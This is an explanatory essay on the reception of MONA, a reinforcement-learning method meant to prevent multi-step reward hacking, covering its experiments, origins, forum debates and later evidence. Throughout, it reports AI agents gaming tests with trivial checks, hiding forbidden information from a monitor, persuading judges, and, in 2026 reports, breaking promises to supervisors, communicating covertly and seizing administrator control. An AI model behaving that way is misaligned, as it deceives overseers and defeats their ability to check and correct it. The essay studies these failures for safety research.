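# Reception and criticism of MONA, the training method co-authored by David K. Elson

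## How MONA works and how much of it was new

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a way of training AI agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and a learning procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Seven researchers at Google DeepMind, including David Elson, developed it to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that score well but that developers would reject if they understood them, even when nobody can detect such plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *MONA* and test it on small tasks, but they do not recommend it for current systems. The paper appeared in January 2025, and David Lindner and two co-authors explained it on the forum LessWrong on 23 January. A revision followed in April, and the paper was published at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences.

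MONA is meant to address reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high reward through behaviour its designer would reject if they understood it. Language models trained on human ratings, for instance, can learn to tell users what they want to hear. Developers mostly respond by changing the reward when they notice the bad behaviour, which works only as long as they can notice it.

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, a single undesired action, such as a flattering reply, receives a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return. A step ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so one turn of a conversation would usually count as one step.

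MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah justify this choice with two assumptions in their forum post, *MONA*. The first is that people can judge a single action more easily than a long sequence, because a single action gives the agent fewer chances to tamper with the evaluation and cannot gradually lead it into situations no human has seen. The second is that a single-step hack usually does less harm, provided the developers keep the steps small.

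### The training rule

Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards of all later steps in the episode. At step $i$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, with the agent in state $s_i$, it looks for the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big)$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Most of the power of RL comes from this second term, since it lets an agent learn a move that brings no reward now but leads to one ten steps later. It also lets an agent learn to use an early move to weaken whatever will judge its later ones.

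MONA drops the sum over future rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in its place. The agent now looks for the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a procedure as elaborate as a research project, but it must make this estimate without using the action's outcome.

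The change to the training code is small. The agent runs through a whole task as usual. The trainers then split the run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it is not already included, and apply the standard update to each step as though it were a complete episode.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. If it has to book a restaurant table, for example, it gets credit for opening the restaurant's website because the overseer expects that to help, whether or not a booking follows. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", which ordinary RL produces by passing later rewards back to earlier actions. With MONA, all the foresight that training puts into the agent comes through the overseer's judgement, so a clever plan earns nothing extra if the overseer cannot see its point.

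### The coding experiment

The Test-driven Development experiment shows the difference most clearly. An agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, receives a simple programming problem in plain English. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second step, it writes the program.

A fixed copy of the same model grades the tests for validity (whether the input is legitimate) and correctness (whether the output is right). It does not grade them for coverage (whether together they would catch a wrong program), so it can approve tests that are too easy. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, and this counts ten times as much as the test-writing score. The agent therefore partly controls how hard it is for its program to score well.

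Some sums make the incentive visible. The pass rates below are invented, and both sets of tests get full marks for validity and correctness.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit to the test-writing step, ordinary RL | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit to the test-writing step, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with all later reward, so trivial tests earn 1.1 and thorough ones 0.7. MONA gives the step 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer either kind. The untrained model wrote tests that were mostly correct and somewhat narrow, and MONA only removes the incentive that would have made them worse.

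The results of the actual training runs were consistent with the calculations. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, varying the random seed. The ordinary RL agents reached a higher observed reward, the score used in training, but the MONA agents did better on ground-truth performance, which the team measured with good tests kept out of training. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary RL agent asked to sort a list of numbers would write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submit a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL agents settled on repeating one test and having the program return a constant.

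Both groups received identical feedback, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting rewards flow back to earlier steps, which is its main strength. The test-quality score serves as the overseer's approval, since good tests help with the final goal only indirectly. Ordinary RL training also used this score, but the score did not prevent the hack.

There are reasons to be cautious about generalizing this result. The prompts told the model that it was "a bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. The researchers did this because Gemini had already trained so much on similar problems that it had no room to improve, and they wanted to test whether MONA could improve a model that did. They believe the prompt affected learning in subtle ways. Without it, they report, ordinary RL still learned the hack and MONA still did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The prompt therefore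 matters more to the claim that MONA teaches useful skills than to the claim that it avoids the hack. The team also worked to make the hack appear. In early versions of the task, the model tried such hacks so rarely that ordinary RL did not learn them either.

A penalty for long programs also favored MONA in the comparison, probably in two ways. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, and in this task a program can check for each expected input and print the matching answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw their agent do this in some runs, but it was not the best strategy under the final reward because such programs are long. The penalty probably also strengthened the multi-step hack in the ordinary RL runs, since a program that returns its input is shorter than one that sorts it.

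### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 in the paper generalizes the argument from the test-writing example. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decision to what it affects and on to the rewards counted in training. An agent has a "control incentive" over an item in the diagram if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that item, to one of those rewards.

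Under ordinary RL, every later state and reward lies on such a path, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for an action are its immediate reward and its approval, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and the state they depend on, but not over anything that comes afterwards.

The agent is still rewarded for the overseer's approval of its current action, so it can gain by making that action look better than it is, for example by persuading a human rater that it will turn out well. It cannot gain by using the current action to set up better approval later.

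The proof is only a few lines long because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion. In the diagram, approval depends only on the present state, so the result would not hold if the overseer looked at outcomes. The theorem also concerns incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model might still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from its RL training.

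### Where the idea came from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, read the forum post and thought he recognized the method. In an earlier post, now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he had described an idea he learned from the grant-maker and AI writer Holden Karnofsky, who had learned it mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In that scheme, the AI thinks inside a sealed environment and then proposes a step in the real world. Occasionally, auditors stop the run before the step goes ahead and rate how reasonable the step looks. Their rating is used to train the AI only on what it did since its previous proposal.

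The earlier work already had both parts of MONA: someone judges each step before its consequences are known, and earlier steps get no credit for later results. Its sealed environment also has a counterpart in MONA, where a step ends as soon as the agent gets a response from the world.

Byrnes asked whether the two were the same, adding that he wasn't accusing anyone of unoriginality. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that they were. He was fairly sure he had got the idea from Christiano or Christiano's blog, and also from Jonathan Uesato, a researcher who probably got it from Christiano. The other authors got it from Shah or Uesato. An older post on the subject, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, also gives Christiano and Uesato the main credit for any new ideas.

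Byrnes was puzzled that the paper treats "process supervision" as different from MONA. The term had come to include training that rates individual steps but still credits earlier steps for later rewards. An agent trained this way learns steps that both look good and lead to a high final score, so it can still learn a hack that looks good. The coding experiment demonstrates this. Shah said the paper's aims included distinguishing MONA from process supervision, stating the idea more rigorously, and showing its benefits in experiments. He also thought the authors had gained a much better sense of how the method would work in practice.

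Farquhar and colleagues cite other precedents: Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval, a 2021 method with a formally similar objective that its inventors used to speed up learning, and a content-recommendation example by Tom Everitt and colleagues that amounts to MONA without the environment's reward. The objective was therefore hardly new in 2025. The larger contribution was the controlled comparison with ordinary RL on language models, since the theorem formalized something people in the field already believed.

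Others asked whether MONA was just reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique in which people rate a chatbot's single responses and the chatbot is trained to get higher ratings. In April 2025, the authors agreed that RLHF is also myopic optimization of human approval, and wrote that in one sense their paper argues that RLHF is safer than training an agent on the outcomes of whole tasks. They said MONA differs because it can also optimize a reward from the environment over a limited number of steps. In the coding task, for example, the score comes from running the program against tests, without human ratings.

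This answer seems right, and it makes MONA less unusual than its name suggests. The two methods are nearly the same for a chatbot that gives one reply at a time, but they differ for agents that act over many steps, where developers have a strong reason to train on final outcomes and MONA requires them not to.

### Elson's part

Elson was one of four core contributors, with Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and David Lindner. According to the contribution statement, Elson and Ian Goodfellow wrote the pilot version of the coding environment, which Lindner then took over and developed. Elson was also responsible for "a promising environment which was not ultimately included in the paper". Shah and Farquhar came up with the initial goals and plan, and Farquhar wrote most of the text.

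The omitted environment may be "Auction", which Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix to the April revision. The descriptions fit, since the team built Auction and left it out of the main paper, but the revision does not connect it with Elson by name.

In Auction, two agents bid against each other in a series of sales. Each has a private limit for each item and, when it wins, earns the difference between that limit and the price. The team gave each agent the higher limit in exactly half the sales. Agents trained by ordinary RL over the whole series should learn to take turns, with the higher-limit bidder winning each sale for a penny. Agents trained by MONA, which learn from one sale at a time, should bid up to their limits.

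The MONA agents bid honestly, as expected, but the ordinary RL agents ended up doing so too. The ordinary agents did try collusion, in one scheme using an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. Their rewards jumped when they colluded, yet they drifted back to honest bidding. The team attributes this to the training setup, in which two agents learned at once over much longer episodes. Since ordinary RL never settled into the hack, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it. It does show that ordinary RL does not always produce the hack, although it reliably did in the main paper's three environments.

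## What short-sighted training costs in capability

An agent that is rewarded only for what its overseer can foresee will not learn good strategies that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match victory over the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer would have rated it poorly when it was played, so the team doubts that an agent trained with MONA could learn to play it.

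An invented example shows what the agent loses and what it may gain in return. Suppose the agent must choose one of three actions, none of which brings immediate reward.

| | Familiar action | Surprising good action | Surprising hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward over the whole task | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| What the result is really worth | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Overseer's estimate | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary RL learns one of the two actions that score 10 but can't distinguish the good surprise from the hack. MONA teaches the familiar action, which is worth 2 points less than the good surprise and 8 points more than the hack. If a share $p$ of surprising high-scoring strategies are good, pursuing them is worth $10p$ on average, which is more than 8 only when $p$ is above 0.8. If a hack is harmful and worth −100 instead of 0, $p$ has to be above about 0.98.

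In Go, $p$ is 1 because the rules define winning exactly, so Move 37 shows MONA's drawback without any of its benefit. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in tasks with a less reliable reward, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people cannot reliably tell which.

The overseer only has to recognize a good strategy, which is usually easier than inventing one, and the agent can explain its reasons before the overseer rates the action. So a MONA agent might learn a move like Move 37 if it could explain the move well enough. But the team warns that such explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely.

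### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems in the paper's appendix describe how good a MONA agent can be. Both rely on a value function, written $v_\pi(s)$, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. The overseer's approval of an action is the expected value of the state $s'$ that the action leads to, so the agent looks for the action $a$ that maximizes

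$$r^{I}(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\, v_\pi(s')$$

In Theorem B.3, $\pi$ is an optimal policy. The expression then gives the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value in every state also acts optimally. In the example above, the overseer would value the surprising good action at 10 and the agent would learn it. Short-sighted optimization therefore does not reduce capability by itself, and any loss comes from errors in the approval. But this overseer already knows the optimal return from every state. Farquhar and colleagues call the result an "existence proof", and it offers little help to anyone building an overseer.

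In Theorem B.4, $\pi$ is the policy of an expert who may be far from perfect. The expression now gives the return from taking action $a$ once and then following the expert's policy. The agent picks the action with the highest such return, so departing from the expert's policy once cannot lower the expected return. Because this holds in every state, the agent does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas an agent trained to imitate the expert makes no improvement.

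With the same numbers, suppose the expert habitually takes an action worth 6. The expert would get 8 from the familiar action but only 3 after the surprising good one, because the expert doesn't know how to follow it up. The MONA agent therefore takes the familiar action, which beats the expert by 2 points but misses the surprising one, worth 10.

Theorem B.4 also makes the demanding assumption that the overseer knows exactly what the expert would achieve from each state. The obvious way to find out is to let the expert continue from that state and observe the result, but MONA rules out approval based on outcomes. The guarantee also concerns observed reward, so if the environment's reward is flawed, the agent may surpass the expert only at earning that flawed reward.

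Developers could try to go further by treating the improved agent as the new expert and repeating the process. This is a standard RL procedure called policy iteration, and in simple settings it reaches the optimum. After a few rounds, however, the overseer would have to evaluate strategies it could no longer understand, and MONA's safety argument depends on the overseer understanding what it approves.

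### Letting the overseer act

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that, for easy tasks such as booking a restaurant, an AI overseer that can judge actions might choose them itself. The commenter then proposed this as a baseline for the experiments, with the overseer picking each move and using tools to observe the result and undo mistakes. The commenter thought this overseer would probably hack no more than the MONA agent and wondered whether it would perform any worse.

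One of the authors replied that the experiments already included something close to this comparison. In both language-model tasks, MONA raised ground-truth performance above its starting level, which is what the model achieves without any training. If the overseer and the agent are the same model, the trained agent did better than the overseer would have alone. The author attributed this partly to feedback that didn't come from a model, such as whether a program passed its tests, and expected real training to include such feedback too.

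This answer is fair in principle, but the coding task is weak evidence for it. Only the agent received the "bad programmer" prompt, so the grader would have started from a higher level if it had written the programs. The author conceded this but thought the result would probably be the same with a capable model not yet tuned for coding. Still, since the agent improved only with that prompt, the task gives no evidence that MONA outperforms an overseer doing the task as well as it can.

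The other task provides better evidence. The agent rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Ordinary RL scored higher only by hiding nationality in the text where the monitor missed it, so its extra score came from behavior the designers did not want. The MONA agent did learn from the correct decisions, which an overseer acting alone would not have seen. Neither experiment tested an overseer that could undo its mistakes.

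### Whether companies would adopt it unprompted

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked why companies were not already using MONA if it worked, since it looked like a scalable way to train agents that use computers. Shah declined to speculate publicly about his own industry, but said he could suggest improvements to any AI company, even one that cared only about capability. He also noted that MONA often lowers observed reward, and in early 2025 he thought there "isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all", so developers would be giving up reward for protection they did not yet need.

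A longer argument followed in February 2025, after the foundation Open Philanthropy published a call for AI safety research. Shah commented that he would have liked more on alignment itself, including work on making MONA competitive with ordinary training. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that such work would change much. He argued that short-sighted objectives are easy to think of, so companies would adopt them unprompted if long-term optimization caused visible problems. Without visible problems, they would need strong evidence of hidden danger before accepting a loss of capability, or "alignment tax", and he did not see where that evidence would come from.

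Shah answered that Roger's two cases left out a third, in which a problem is hidden but its effects are measurable. He imagined a coding agent that ordinary RL has taught to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. Nobody notices the habit, and when the programs fail in use, the developers conclude that they can't anticipate everything. If they then train a second agent with MONA, they may find that its code has far fewer bugs. They would then have a commercial reason to switch, even though they never identified the hack.

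Roger summarized Shah's argument: developers would keep patching individual failures without seeing their common cause, and research done beforehand could show them that MONA prevents many such failures with acceptable drawbacks. Shah broadly agreed but thought practice with MONA mattered more. He said a company that first tried it after problems appeared would get a bad agent, because it would not yet know how to provide good approval. He thought changing the training code was about as hard as setting up ordinary RL, and that companies could use MONA in production "basically immediately". For him, the biggest open question by far was how to provide approval that makes an agent perform well, and he did not think anyone had even attempted to answer it.

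By the end, Shah and Roger disagreed less than they had seemed to. Neither wanted companies to use MONA yet, and Shah agreed that there was little to gain from refining the training algorithm itself. Roger found the coding scenario at least plausible and supported research that would either reduce the loss of capability or find hidden long-term hacks with catastrophic consequences. They still disagreed about how likely such hacks were in the models Roger cared about most, those that companies would use to speed up safety research. For that work, he would rather give up the same amount of capability by using weaker models where possible, or by adding controls that limit the harm a model can do.

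Both positions depend on how much capability is lost by using MONA, and Shah said that nobody knew. He also noted that Roger might be the first person he knew of to call MONA obvious, when the usual reaction was that it obviously wouldn't perform well. Shah's case for early research seems stronger, because a company that waits for proof that MONA is worth the lost capability has no reason to run the experiments that could provide that proof.

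### Long and realistic tasks

Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked for such experiments, on tasks not chosen for being hackable and with more effort to bring MONA's performance closer to that of ordinary RL. One of the authors said the team wanted to see them too. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but struggled to get any multi-step RL working on language models, with or without MONA. The author expected this to be easier by then, but the core team had moved on and hoped others would take up the work.

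No test of MONA on long, realistic tasks appears to have come out by December 2026. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces and extends one of the original experiments in a gridworld, a small grid on which a simple agent pushes blocks, and leaves transfer to realistic domains for future work. It considers medicine, driving and content recommendation, and in each the main obstacle is constructing the approval signal.

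Ordinary RL has moved towards much longer tasks. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a mid-sized language model to work as a team of up to nine agents, in episodes lasting more than five hours. Every word from every agent gets the same credit, based on the outcome of the whole episode. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports gains on search and agent tasks from a method that uses credit passed between turns, which MONA removes. These results suggest that such credit is valuable on long tasks, but it is unknown how much of that value good approval could replace.

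In a later forum thread, a commenter suggested that the most valuable work for AI may depend on long memory, and that developers may come to reward agents for results that take a year or even ten to arrive. The commenter had come to think that many of these tasks cannot be broken into pieces short enough to keep outcome-based training brief, though this did not mean that MONA was certain to fail.

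MONA lets an agent work through a task of any length, but someone must be able to judge, partway through, whether a step helped. That is easy for a restaurant booking and may be impossible for the first month of a research project, when even good scientists disagree about what is promising. The objection is therefore strongest for work where a surprising strategy would be most valuable.

Developers can make the steps larger. Shah suggested that a computer-using agent might take perhaps a hundred clicks or keystrokes per step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They say this could severely limit a strongly superhuman agent.

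Developers can also lengthen the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count towards an action. The agent then learns from real rewards over those steps and from the overseer's approval of where they lead. In the gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to find the hack. Longer horizons do not always improve performance, however. They constructed a three-step problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns the maximum return of 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a bad outcome on the third.

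### Reward hacking in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could probably still detect and patch their hacks. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception where developers cannot tolerate rare, disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since the failures that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect.

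Shah's observation that there was little serious reward hacking no longer holds. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated monitors.

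These figures do not show how much MONA would have helped. The 10% includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as hackable ones, and Anthropic does not separate single-step hacks from multi-step ones. Anthropic describes one hack in which Mythos Preview added many caveats to its answers to satisfy a reward for honesty. That hack needs only one step, so MONA would not have removed the incentive for it.

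*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives clearer evidence of multi-step hacking. It is a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. An early action of this kind helps the model only through what it does later. OpenAI's models also exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

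Under MONA, taking over an internal system would have earned credit only if it brought an immediate reward or the overseer approved of it. The case for trying MONA is therefore much stronger than it was in January 2025. These hacks do not yet justify adopting it, because people eventually detected them, and MONA's distinctive benefit is against hacks that nobody can detect. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, although their methods have become more sophisticated.

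When its own models cheated, Anthropic mostly responded by repairing environments, rebuilding its review process and improving its monitors. It does not mention shortening the optimization horizon. This looks more like the patching Shah expected than the unprompted switch to short-sighted objectives that Roger predicted. But it is a weak test of their disagreement, because Anthropic blames tasks that models could cheat on or could not solve honestly, and nobody has shown how much of the cheating came from crediting early steps with later rewards.

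## Whether the overseer's approval is good enough

A MONA agent learns whatever its overseer rewards, so the method can be no better than the overseer's judgment. Kokotajlo raised this concern in a comment on the forum post by Farquhar and colleagues. He pictured a computer-using agent trained on a trillion small actions. Three models would debate each action for about 10,000 tokens, one arguing for it, one against it and one judging, and the judge's verdict would become the reward. None of them would see what the action led to. He worried that training would "basically hack the judges" and produce actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing. He wondered whether the problem might disappear above some level of ability, or when the judges were copies of the agent with more time to think.

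Shah replied that Kokotajlo seemed to be describing a fairly weak agent, and he was not sure why it would hack its judge. He gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but the overseer can see the history, so they should then approve going back and clicking "Book", and they are unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. The agent would waste some clicks but still book tables. Shah also recommended showing the overseer the screen that immediately follows each action, and grouping small actions into larger steps. He thought a single human or language model could judge an agent this weak without debate. He took no position on whether the agent would match one trained on outcomes.

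This works well for lapses of attention, which the next judgment can correct. Kokotajlo worries about errors that repeat. If a judge consistently overrates some kind of action, training will teach the agent to take it, and looking at the history won't help. Showing the judge the next screen does help, because a useless action then also has to produce a convincing screen to win approval. This is a small exception to the rule that approval must not depend on consequences.

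The coding experiment offers some evidence on this point. Apart from small rewards for format and for the number of tests, the MONA agent learned to write tests only from the grading model's judgment. That model worked out each expected answer and gave a test 1 point if both the input and the answer were right, 0.3 if only one was, and 0 otherwise. If the agent had learned to pass off wrong tests as right, its programs would probably have done worse, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the programs kept improving on the held-out tests. Still, the expected output of a short function is among the easiest things an overseer will have to check. The loan task provides less evidence, because neither agent had much to gain by deceiving the monitor, whose penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1.

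### Raters helped by debating models

Caleb Biddulph, the co-author who ran the gridworld experiments, had come up with a scheme much like Kokotajlo's while thinking about models that reason at length before answering. In his version, a human rater sees a problem, the intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Models debate which step is better until the rater is convinced. For example, one model might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier.

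A judge model learns to imitate human raters' choices, and the debaters learn to convince the judge. The judge's scores then train the model that supplies MONA's approval. The raters continue rating throughout, so they see what the agent does as it improves. They mark down any step they can't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several smaller steps that reach the same conclusion. The agent therefore gives up some speed to remain understandable.

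All this assumes that a person helped by debaters is hard enough to fool that the ratings remain useful. Biddulph thought this assumption "pretty safe" for agents that are below superhuman level and reason for less than a million tokens. Beyond those limits, he accepted that raters might become so confused that their ratings were unrelated to real success. He argued that MONA would still be an improvement, because it is easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step.

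That comparison is convincing when a person also has to judge the result, but less so when the result is easy to check. Anyone can phone the restaurant and ask about the booking, whereas someone rating a step halfway through has to predict the result. The debaters might also collude. Biddulph thought it would make sense to use copies of the agent as debaters and judge unless there was reason to fear this.

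### Hacks that fit into one step

Even with a careful overseer, the agent has an incentive for single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider this easier to catch and less harmful than multi-step hacking, partly because an agent has less to gain within a single step from seeking resources or influence, which are useful for almost any long-term goal. They expect a single-step hack to produce something useless more often than something dangerous.

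The coding task deducted 0.002 points per character, which removed the incentive to list the expected test answers one by one. Passing every test earns at most 1 point, so a program with ten 50-character branches would lose the whole point, while a genuine 100-character solution would lose only 0.2. Developers use the same kind of remedy under ordinary RL. MONA's advantage is that the remaining hacks should be easier to notice, because each one lies within a step that the overseer is already judging.

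More recent evidence makes the remaining problem look harder. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example they selected, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

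To measure the tendency, they trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The grader and the leadership disagree in both sets, so an assumption that they agree cannot explain why a model follows the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

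| | Early in RL training | Late in RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was given any documents. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use.

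Højmark and colleagues did not test MONA or vary how training credited earlier steps, so their results don't show whether approval of single steps would make a model more or less reward-seeking. But the results weaken Shah's reason for setting Kokotajlo's objection aside, because a model well short of superhuman ability had learned to follow its grader against its developers' wishes.

They also bear on both parts of the argument that single-step hacks are the easier problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may change only what a model believes its grader rewards, so patching a hack could teach the model what the overseer checks. Hacks may also do more than produce useless output. When Redwood Research, another AI safety group, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's average shift towards the grader's preferences on one feature of coding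 style rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less. If the first result carries over to MONA, tolerating small hacks could make an agent more inclined to please its overseer in general.

### How large a step, and how long a horizon

Farquhar and colleagues call their reasoning about single-step hacks "a pragmatic argument". It works only if each step is small enough to judge accurately, because a very long step can be as hard to judge as a sequence of short ones.

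This is in tension with Shah's advice to group about a hundred clicks or keystrokes into one step. A single click may well be too small for an overseer to tell whether it helps. But under the paper's definition, a step ends whenever the agent gets a response it could react to, so an agent that watches the screen between clicks takes a hundred steps. Training that credits those steps as a unit in effect lengthens the optimization horizon, and can teach the agent a hack spread across them.

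The paper gives a rule for such intermediate cases, called $M$-step myopia. At step $i$, the agent looks for the action that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j, a_j) + r^{A}(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})\Big)$$

The sum covers rewards from the current step and the next $M$ steps, and the approval replaces all later rewards. This rule excludes those later rewards completely, whereas a discount factor alone would gradually reduce their weight.

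Rewards beyond the agent's horizon can still influence its current action indirectly, because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later, and training shapes those later actions with rewards that lie further ahead. An agent could also learn a hack longer than its horizon if the preparation happened to be rewarded early. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than optimizing directly for such hacks, but it means they cannot prove that a given horizon rules out hacks above a given length.

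### The camera and the two blocks

They explored the trade-off in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld among their three environments. An agent on a small grid, usually 4×4, is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole in the bottom left corner. The episode ends when a camera at the other end of the bottom row detects a block going into the hole. The agent earns 1 point per block and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves.

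The hack is to push a block into the camera's line of sight and then get both blocks into the hole. Even if this takes all 50 moves, it earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, while an honest run always earns less than 1.

The team simulated an overseer by computing the best policy for a corrected reward, which deducts a point for a second block. They used that policy's expected return from each position as the approval, and added random noise to simulate a worse overseer. They also added approval to the reward at every step within the horizon, which differs slightly from the formula above. They counted horizons from 1, so horizon 1 is MONA.

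With exact approval, the agent learned the hack only at horizons longer than 1. Noise in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with heavy noise the team could find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

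In another run, training started from a neural network policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behavior in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and does not merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

The team could choose a safe horizon because it could count the hacks. In a variant with four semi-transparent blocks, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers facing unknown hacks cannot count them and, according to Farquhar and colleagues, would have to make a conservative estimate.

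The noise is also a poor model of the failure Kokotajlo described, because it makes the overseer wrong at random positions on the grid, while a persuasive agent would bias its overseer towards whatever the agent had learned to present well. The gridworld experiment shows that MONA can tolerate an inaccurate overseer, but it doesn't include one that the agent could persuade.

### Replacing exact approval with a trained model

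Nobody can compute exact approval outside a toy world, so Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried training a model to provide the approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026).

| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from the original team's released data. They confirm the published contrast, but Heath did not repeat those training runs. Only the last column is new, and its zero is hard to interpret because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

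Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best run used 1,536, or roughly 30 full-length attempts if a training step is one move on the grid. The agent's average return of −0.363 is about what one would expect if it usually wandered until time ran out, losing 0.5 points per attempt. A useful comparison would be ordinary RL trained for the same small number of steps, but Heath uses the fully trained runs instead. If ordinary RL didn't hack within 3,072 steps either, the absence of hacking couldn't be attributed to the learned approval.

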